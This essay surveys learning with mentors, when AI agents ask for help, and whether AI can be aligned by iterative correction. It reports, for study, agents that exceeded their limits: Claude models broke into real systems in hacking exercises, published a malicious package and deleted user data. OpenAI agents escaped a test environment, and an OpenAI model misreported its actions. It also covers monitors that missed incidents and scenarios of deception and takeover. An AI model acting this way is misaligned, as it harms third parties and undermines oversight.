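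Traps do not cause this exponent, since Ortner and Ryabko's learner has the same one in continuous worlds where every error is recoverable. Kosoy's learner avoids it because, with finitely many states, it does not need to measure similarity. In the method's defense, a good encoding may need only a few numbers even when the raw data are an image with thousands of pixels. But someone has to find this encoding, and the theorem does not show how.

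Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner a set of recorded decisions at the start. Hospitals, for example, have many years of records of what surgeons did. Such records could replace many of the learner's questions, though they are likely to be thinnest for the unusual cases where the learner most needs help.

Plaut and colleagues also say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The version for smoothed inputs must build a finite list of policies that closely approximates the policy class. For a class with VC dimension 10 and a million rounds, the proven upper bound on the list's length is about 10^76 policies. Methods that avoid writing out the list exist for related problems, but they leave using those methods here to future work.

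The result has three further limits. The learner must observe the state of the world completely, and it must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising unfamiliar cases without error. It must also know the class that contains the mentor's policy. This requirement resembles Kosoy's condition that the true world be on the list, but it is easier to satisfy because the class may be infinite and describes one person's decisions instead of the whole world. If the mentor follows a policy outside the class, the bound on the number of errors no longer holds.

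### Learning without the mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, at least for a while, and Plaut and colleagues point out that people also learn caution from experiences that are bad but not fatal. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning is more careful afterwards. Their model leaves out this kind of learning because the learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can always abstain, which earns 0 and reveals nothing. Otherwise it commits, following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, so committing cannot be disastrous in a situation close to a familiar one.

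Caution is provably necessary. Suppose the reward for committing falls steadily with distance from the familiar, and situations are sometimes so far from it that the average distance is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Ordinary bandit algorithms begin this way, by trying every action once.

But caution is not always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L = 1, and every situation is 1,000 away from the familiar. Committing may earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the learner cannot tell which from what it knows. If it never commits, it may miss a total reward of 1,000, but committing even once to find out may lose 999. The regret averaged over the two possibilities is about 500 at best, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

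Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where it has not already observed that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer tasks, because they leave more time to make up for a moderate loss. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, average regret goes to zero. Like the bound for learning with a mentor, this bound gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows.

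The learner doesn't need a mentor here because it has a safe default action, much like the learner in Wu and colleagues' conservative bandits. That suits a program that reads X-rays and can leave a difficult one to the hospital's usual procedure, but not a surgical robot halfway through an operation, where doing nothing may be fatal.

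## Whether a learner knows when to ask and whether a mentor can answer

The theorems of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues show how much a learner gains from a mentor who can step in, but they assume that the learner recognises when to ask and that the mentor gives a good answer in time. Plaut and colleagues have in mind a doctor who supervises AI surgeons, or a backup driver in a self-driving car. In their model, the learner never misjudges what is unfamiliar and the mentor always answers before the learner acts. We can learn only by observation how closely real machines and people meet these assumptions.

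### Robots that call for help

Engineers met the problem early with machines that get stuck. A robot arm that pushes an object off a table cannot pick it up again, so someone has to watch the robot and put the object back. PAINT, the algorithm in *When to Ask for Help*, lets the robot call that person itself:

1. In every state, a classifier estimates how likely it is that the robot can still get back to its starting point alone. When the estimate falls below 50 per cent, the robot requests help.
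2. Before help arrives, the robot can take a fixed number of random actions, which give the classifier more examples of states with no way out.
3. The person resets the scene and marks which of the recent states were reversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person only has to find that one. They check the middle of the record, then the middle of the half that must contain it, and so on. For a record of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 checks.
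4. The classifier trains on the new labels. The robot learns to avoid irreversible states because entering one earns less than any reward in the task.

In simulation, the robot needed 80 resets for a task that involved moving a mug and 124 for one that involved inserting a peg, or about one reset every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. Resets became rarer as training went on. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

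These robots ask for help only once they are stuck, which is too late for safety. This works because a person can pick up the peg and put it back. "Irreversible" here means only that the robot cannot undo the change by itself, which is much milder than a trap. In a simulated maze with trenches, the robot learned less efficiently without the random actions in step 2, because its classifier was trained on examples of fewer ways to get stuck. A learner surrounded by real traps cannot collect such examples.

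The classifier is also least reliable on kinds of irreversible states it hasn't seen before. If irreversible states first appear late in training, it may label them reversible, and the robot then waits far too long before asking for help. In the maze, the classifier made the opposite error and labelled everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the robot could have left. This did no harm because the robot had no reason to go there, but it suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the usual route rather than danger.

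In *Trial without Error*, an experiment from 2017, William Saunders and colleagues had a person decide when to intervene. The person watched a program learn Atari games for about four hours and blocked actions that were about to cause a catastrophe. A second program learned from these decisions and then took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe when they were easy to recognise, but let some through when they were more complex. Dangerous tasks require harmful actions to be blocked before they happen, as they were here. But someone has to watch every step until the second program takes over, and that program then has only old examples to guide it when it faces unfamiliar dangers.

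### How often language models guess

A language model can state in plain words that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how often models do so, using factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer costs nothing. A second measure, the "hallucination rate", covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

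hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

A model that gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25 per cent.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. In late October, it was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent.

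The published scores also allow a rough calculation of what a model does with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score, so it is the best choice for a quiz. But if every wrong answer could be fatal and a person can handle the questions the model declines, Gemini 4 Argon is about six times safer, because it leaves half of the questions to the person. The mentor theorems have the same trade-off between safety and self-sufficiency.

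Knowing more and admitting ignorance seem to be largely separate abilities. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort, so more reasoning does not necessarily make a model more willing to decline. Progress between model generations is also uneven. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but on the revised set of questions the rate then rose from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for its successor.

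Part of the explanation may be how developers score their models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p then gains on average from answering only if

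p > c / (1 + c)

Without a penalty for errors, guessing always raises a model's expected score. With c = 1, as in the net score above, guessing raises it whenever the model is more than 50 per cent confident. If an error does 999 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should ask unless it is more than 99.9 per cent confident. So a model trained to maximise the net score would guess far too often for dangerous work, even if it knew exactly how likely it was to be right. Its developers would have to set the penalty to match the harm an error would do.

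An operator also cannot get the right figure for a particular job from published rates. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. Artificial Analysis put the rate for the same model at 51 per cent. The gap between the two sources most likely comes from different questions and a different denominator. Both sets of figures show the new model doing better than the old one, but a hospital cannot learn from either how often the model would guess about its patients.

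### Evidence that a model explained away

Declining a quiz question is also easier than noticing partway through a long task that the situation has changed. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models failed to notice or to act on what they noticed. Each model was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, without human involvement.

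In July, Anthropic first reported three incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that everything they could reach was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

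The best evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic's researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only three results, about 1 per cent, to be real. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

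This weakens the case for certifying a learner by testing whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs. Mythos 5 could recognise them, and would have done well in a test that presented them separately, but it stopped using that ability once it had committed to a plan. Researchers paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose the plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By its 250th action, about 15 per cent did.

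Recognising the danger didn't reliably make the model cautious either. In one experiment, the researchers replayed the moment just before the model committed to the plan and added evidence that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Unlike the algorithms in the mentor theorems, a language model has no fixed rule that makes it ask for help when it recognises danger.

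Clear statements from outside worked better. When the researchers inserted an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. An instruction given to such an agent only once, at the start of a 30-hour task, may therefore have little effect by the end.

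In another incident, an internal research model did test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was dealing with a complete replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, since the model carried on in most of the researchers' replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 needed somebody to tell when it tried to abort its task, but the exercise provided nobody. It found no way to abort and then broke into outside systems.

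In the fourth case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had a similar name. It rarely questioned this assumption, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Asking the organisers one question would probably have prevented the loss. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Restricting the model's permissions would have been even more reliable. If the organisers had cut the exercise off from the internet, as they intended, the model could not have reached the company whatever it concluded. A backup would have helped only with the deleted records, because it cannot take back copied data.

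Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, and found no attempt by the model to hide it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions outside the misconfigured exercise, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

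### What deployed agents ask about

Incidents during hacking exercises are a poor guide to everyday behaviour. The broadest evidence on everyday behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on data from Claude Code, a programming agent that by default needs the user's approval for each action, and on a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

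Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than its users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that the model can detect when it needs help, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The reasons for stopping are less encouraging, because only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval before an action. In 35 per cent, the agent asked the user to choose between approaches. In 21 per cent it needed test results or other diagnostic information, in 13 per cent the request was vague, and in 12 per cent it lacked a password or other access. An agent can be very good at finding out what its user wants and still fail to ask before taking a step the user would have forbidden.

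Irreversible actions made up only 0.8 per cent of the sample. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, so most are far from catastrophic, but they add up over a long task. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action, assuming they occur independently.

Because this share is low, a practical rule would be to require approval for irreversible steps and let agents do everything else freely. A person would then review about eight actions in a thousand. The agent would not need to judge when it is uncertain, but somebody or something would still have to recognise the irreversible steps beforehand. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified each action separately, but several harmless steps can together have a permanent effect, as when an agent moves the only copy of a file into a temporary folder and later empties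 the folder.

To settle whether learners know when to ask, researchers would have to place dangerous situations among ordinary work, using kinds of danger that the developers had kept out of training, and count how often the agent acts without asking. If it asked in all of 3,000 independent dangerous cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails to ask in fewer than one in 1,000. It would also have to act without asking in most of the harmless cases, since an agent that always asks would pass the first test without recognising danger.

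The test would mean little if the agent could tell that it was a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment cannot show what they would do in a real system. It is easier to show that agents fail to ask when they should. If they repeatedly failed to ask about one kind of danger under realistic conditions, operators in that field could not rely on them to ask about it.

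### Approving a plan is harder than showing one

In the theorems, when the agent asks for help, the mentor demonstrates an action, and for Kosoy the mentor need only be "sane". Users of today's agents usually approve or reject what the agent proposes instead.

A guarantee that holds when the mentor demonstrates actions does not extend to a mentor who approves the learner's proposals. The difference matters most when the learner is more capable than the mentor. Suppose a junior doctor is the mentor to a much better diagnostician. She can always name a standard treatment that is safe, but she may be unable to judge whether an unusual treatment the diagnostician proposes is safe too. If she rejects everything she doesn't understand, the patients are as safe as under her own care, but they gain little from the diagnostician's skill. If she starts to approve proposals because earlier ones turned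 out well, she no longer provides an independent check.

Human involvement already declines as tasks get harder. Anthropic found some form of it in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because actions were sometimes classified as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic says involvement likely declines because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, probably take on more of the complex work.

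People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. On this view, a good supervisor doesn't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters, and requiring approval each time would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

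This is plausible for programming, where people can test a change before they release it, but less convincing elsewhere. Interrupting an agent prevents harm only if the user reacts before it is done, and an irreversible action is over at once. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and in 17 per cent of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't include dangerous actions that users failed to notice, so a rise in interruptions may mean better supervision or, as Anthropic concedes, just harder tasks.

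A second AI system could also serve as the mentor, or at least as a guard. When Anthropic tested several such monitors on the incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The ones that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

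A human mentor who hears only the agent's account of a situation could make the same mistake. If the agent asks whether it may continue with a simulated exercise, the mentor will probably say yes. Showing the reviewer the raw results without the agent's commentary may partly fix this. In the experiment with the fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies that saw only the results were right most of the time.

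### Tired, slow and mistaken mentors

Asking more often can be less safe, because each question takes up some of the mentor's attention. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. If it asks about 100 of them, including 16 of the dangerous ones, a careful mentor who catches 95 per cent misses about one. The agent takes the other four without asking, so about five dangerous actions get through. If it asks about all 10,000 and the mentor starts to skim, catching only 70 per cent, six get through. These numbers are invented, but the conditions for fatigue exist. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, long enough for approval to become a habit.

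A mentor who responds too slowly can be as bad as none. If a backup driver needs five seconds to take over at 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 150 metres first. The learner would have to ask before the danger arises, which is harder than recognising a danger already present. Mythos 5's malicious package shows how short the time can be. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, but the model still used access details from one to enter a real database. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, went unnoticed for about seven months.

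Mentors also make mistakes. The mentor in the model of Plaut and colleagues may be mediocre but always follows the same policy, and tired people don't do that. For example, a radiologist who normally orders a biopsy for every 3 mm spot might dismiss one at the end of a night shift. The learner stores that answer and then treats it as a precedent for dismissing similar spots.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on the rest of the algorithm. With Hedge, a single wrong answer barely changes the weights, so the learner will usually go on proposing a biopsy and never use the bad precedent. A learner that discards every policy inconsistent with an answer would discard the right policy after one mistake. Asking two people helps if their errors are independent. If each is wrong 2 per cent of the time, both are wrong in one case in 2,500. The second opinion adds almost nothing if both people rely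 on the same misleading account from the agent.

To test whether mentors can recognize dangerous requests, researchers could mix requests known to be dangerous into a normal working day and measure how many the mentors catch. They would need to vary how many requests a mentor handles, how long the shift has lasted and how much time there is to answer. Most importantly, they would need to compare the catch rate on tasks the mentor could do unaided with the rate on tasks only the agent can do. If the two rates were about the same, people could supervise systems more capable than themselves by approving the systems' plans. If the rate were much lower on tasks only the agent can do, mentors would have to go back to demonstrating safe actions, and the agent could safely go beyond those demonstrations only where other evidence, such as Kosoy's list of possible worlds, rules out a trap.

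## Whether people can build AI by trial and correction

The people who build AI also learn from mistakes. They build a system, use it, correct what goes wrong, and repeat the process with the next one. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) notes that most technical fields rely on this design loop and that people are good at it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if the loop also works for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Because the loop resembles no-regret learning, a permanent mistake could break it too.

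### How the design loop fits the theory

| In the theory | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Round | A training run or a release |
| Advisors | Competing designs and safety methods |
| Loss | The harm a system does and the benefits it fails to bring |
| Trap | A release or a loss of control that nobody can reverse |

No-regret learning fits AI development only loosely, partly because developers get so few rounds. A developer that chooses among ten designs and sees only the results of the one it releases has a bandit problem. The bound for EXP3 then guarantees nothing until about the 47th release, even in a world without traps. Real developers should do better, because they know a lot beforehand and learn far more from a training run than a single number.

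The advisors also change. A safety method that works on this year's model may fail on next year's, so there may be no fixed best advisor to compare against.

The theory has a single learner, but several companies release models into the same world. Suppose five developers release ten models each, and every release has a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If one developer releases none, it rises only to about 67 per cent. Developers make different choices about when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue.

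Finally, a bandit algorithm receives its loss as a number after every round, but developers have to find out what harm a system has done. Wentworth mainly worries that they won't discover it.

### Failures that nobody sees

Wentworth mentions two well-known ways for the loop to fail. AI systems' abilities might jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system might behave well to deceive its developers. But he focuses on simpler failures that require neither.

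One is that corrections can hide problems. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but stop the program from reporting others, so it fails silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers are no better off, and nobody works on the errors that no longer appear.

Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people judge an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system on those judgements. This fixes some faults but also favours behaviour whose faults people systematically overlook, even if the system is not very capable and has no plan to deceive anyone. He expects a company to see early signs of a serious problem, try to train it away, and only make it harder to notice.

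Developers may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, but it never occurs to him to ask about that. Testing the generator doesn't reveal the danger, because it works as intended.

An AI adviser could suggest the right questions, but someone would have to check its advice. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser warns of an explosion, and another says the work is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right. People have the same difficulty choosing human experts in fields they don't understand.

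Some harm also takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test would have revealed its harm to people, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

Wentworth takes his last reason from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes. But the real goal is less crime, and a police force can also reduce reports by discouraging complaints. Christiano fears that AI will make society much better at reaching measurable goals while falling further short of the real ones, perhaps without people ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

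One could object that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that humanity survived only because it was hard to wipe out with 20th-century technology. He thinks past failures were recoverable because technology was limited, not because people noticed them in time.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Most of Wentworth's examples are about noticing a failure, which is different from being able to reverse it. The table gives an example of each combination of the two.

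| | People can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice it quickly | A chatbot insults customers | A company publishes a model that turns out to help build weapons |
| People notice it late or never | A program fails silently | Plans for a fusion generator spread before anyone sees that it can be a bomb |

Only the cases in the right-hand column violate recoverability. Silent errors break the no-regret guarantee differently, by depriving the learner of feedback. Suppose a design has a flaw that loses 0.1 a round and never shows up in tests, and a rival design does not have the flaw. The developer has no reason to switch, so its average regret stays at 0.1 forever, although it could end the loss at any time by switching.

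Hidden faults and irreversible releases need different remedies. Better tests help with hidden faults but cannot reverse a release, and the ability to withdraw a model is useless if nobody notices that it is harmful. A fault can also do permanent damage before anyone notices it. Countries stopped selling leaded petrol, but that did not undo the harm to people who had grown up with it.

### When no single decision matters much

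Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* covers both problems in one definition. A situation is "low-stakes" if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from humans.

Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total value of the outcome, if every later decision is as it should be. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before the developers can retrain the system on what it has just done. Christiano's goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned one, over T decisions, by at most

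C × ρ × k × √T

where C is a constant. Suppose a million decisions are worth 1 each, ρ is 1 and k is 100. Ignoring the constant, the limit is then 100,000, or 10 per cent of the total. If the delay is 1,000 decisions, or if one decision can destroy a value of 10, the limit rises to a million and guarantees nothing. A trap makes ρ as large as the whole remaining future.

To see why the goal is achievable when ρ and k are small, let U_t(y) be the value of everything that follows if the system does y in round t and behaves as it should from then on. If y_t is what it actually did and y*_t is what an aligned system would have done, then

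total shortfall = sum over all rounds of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)

Like standard regret, this compares choices in the situations the system itself has reached. But U_t includes the future, so the sum counts everything lost when a decision leads into a trap. If the developers could calculate U_t exactly, they could train the system on it, and an ordinary regret bound would limit the sum. New situations would cause errors for a while, but retraining would correct them before they added up to much. The proof works only for convex loss functions, and the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

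The remaining problem is knowing U_t, or at least judging decisions well enough. Christiano therefore does not regard low stakes as safe. Even if every big change took thousands of small steps, things could get steadily worse while humans understood none of the steps. He and Wentworth agree that correction fails when people cannot tell good decisions from bad ones.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the stakes will not stay low. His argument runs as follows:

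1. Below some level of ability, a badly designed AI system cannot kill everyone, so its developers can learn from its failures. Above that level it can, and then nobody gets a second try.
2. Developers therefore have to do their safety training below the dangerous level.
3. Whatever the training achieves must carry over to much more capable systems in very different circumstances.
4. Some problems may first appear only above the dangerous level. A system cannot face a real opportunity to overpower its developers, for example, until it is able to do so.
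5. Developers cannot wait indefinitely, because he expects others to reach the same level about two years after the first.

Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a century which ideas solve the problem. He is pessimistic because they have only one try at the dangerous level and little time to prepare for it.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. But he accuses Yudkowsky of moving from this claim to a much stronger one, that experiments before the critical try teach nothing about alignment. Researchers can build and study small models of the failures they fear, and Christiano expects AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous.

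He also rejects the third step, because developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually grows, rather than train a weak system and hope that its good behaviour survives a great leap in ability. This resembles SafeOpt, which moves from one safe setting to the next and never goes further than the evidence supports. But SafeOpt's users have to know how steeply safety can fall between neighbouring settings. Nobody knows this for AI systems, and if Yudkowsky's fourth step is right, safety could fall suddenly between two models of almost equal ability.

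They also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky supposes that about half of the alignment problems will appear only after systems have started to deceive their developers. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception beforehand. If they solve it, they can observe the later problems too. If they don't, the later problems make no difference, because deception alone is enough for disaster.

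The reply about gradual training is convincing if ability grows gradually. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a case in which gradual progress produces a system that can do research by itself, and a jump in ability follows unless someone intervenes. Developers would then have little time to correct the system that matters most, despite plenty of practice correcting weaker ones.

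Christiano concedes that companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so failures in the market will not force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks the science is only somewhat harder than in other fields, but that institutions will find it vastly harder to act on.

### Making the fatal mistakes in training

If a mistake would be fatal in the real world, developers can try to provoke it beforehand. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes a model in which a judge can tell whether any record of observations and actions, real or invented, is catastrophic. The judge is available only during training. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

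With unlimited computing power, the developers could run the system in every possible environment, add every catastrophe to its training data and repeat until none is left. If an environment consists of just 100 yes-or-no observations, there are about 10^30 of them, so Christiano suggests a second AI system that looks for the dangerous ones:

1. The second system, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and tries to make the first one do something catastrophic.
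2. If it succeeds, the first system trains on the record with a reward of −1, the adversary receives +1, and the count of games starts again from zero.
3. If it fails, the adversary receives −1 and they play another game.
4. After a chosen number of games in a row without a catastrophe, the first system may act once in the real world.

Unlike a mentor, the judge never has to answer before the system acts. The method does not need real-world mistakes to be recoverable, but it assumes that the adversary finds the relevant dangers and the judge recognises them. Christiano says the method has serious problems and will not be enough by itself. He thinks a human judging a powerful system has to work with AI systems that are together more competent than the one in training.

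A reader pointed out the further assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the world does. This is false if the judge looks only at outcomes, since there could be a world in which disaster follows every action. The judge therefore has to decide whether the system made a bad decision, not just whether things ended badly.

Developers already use a simpler version of this method. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, internal and external testers look for "jailbreaks", inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules, and the company checks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier tests. OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it. The method suits jailbreaks because they are easy to recognise. It would suit the bomb hidden in the fusion generator much less well, because the judge would first have to think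 of that possibility.

### Could a very careful project succeed?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) asks whether iteration is certain to fail even under good conditions. He imagines an AI called Yunna, which can run as thousands of copies, each about as capable as a very clever human. Her developers have trained her, imperfectly, to accept correction and shutdown. They can read her reasoning, study her internal workings, set traps to catch bad behaviour, and decide how many copies run and how fast.

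Harms considers such a project reckless and thinks it would probably fail, but he doesn't find any of Wentworth's reasons decisive. Watchful developers might notice a jump in ability and stop. A system that mostly accepts correction might help look for its own faults. Several philosophers could examine a reworded version of its arguments, to reduce the influence of its skill at persuasion.

He groups Wentworth's reasons into three independent dangers and gives a 25 per cent chance that a jump in ability ruins the project, 50 per cent for deception and 70 per cent for confusion about the goal. The chance of success is then

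0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

Harms presents this as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent if the dangers tended to occur together, with the same careless projects running into all three, and it could be zero if they tended to occur separately.

Wentworth replied in the comments that training acts on what a system produces, not on how it thinks. It can reward Yunna for reporting that she has searched her mind for faults, but a convincing report would earn the same reward if she hadn't searched. Harms compared the situation to teaching algebra. A pupil who gives the right answer once may have cheated, but each harder test passed without help is further evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks that people who rely on such indirect evidence are usually not measuring what they think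 they are. He accepts that market feedback can work when enough customers can recognise a fault.

Harms is right that imperfect tests can still provide evidence. Whether they provide enough depends on whether they miss the dangerous faults, and neither he nor Wentworth has data on this.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal), Zeff (2026) reported that Astra was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe.

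This is good evidence that trial and correction can work. The developers noticed a serious fault before any customer did and gave up a valuable product because of it. Since the company still controlled the model, it could cancel the release without recalling anything.

It is weaker evidence against Wentworth. OpenAI found the dishonesty and unauthorised actions because it was already testing for them, and it would not cancel a release over a fault that every test missed. The model was also worse than its predecessor in some areas, so corrections to one model do not reliably carry over to the next. OpenAI plans to concentrate on making future models safer. If it trains them until they pass the same tests, a better score could mean that they are more honest or only that their dishonesty is harder to detect.

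Things can also go wrong before a release. Jain told reporters that development has to be safe inside the company as well (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had learned this earlier in the year, when its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, according to Seetharaman at Reuters. OpenAI had time to make a correction, but the accident happened during testing, when mistakes are supposed to be harmless.

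### How much time there is for corrections

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about three weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Short gaps between releases give developers more chances to correct a model, but less time to discover what was wrong with the last one.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizons are uncertain, but the doubling time is fairly reliable. It changed by less than 10 per cent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness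 check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human working times.

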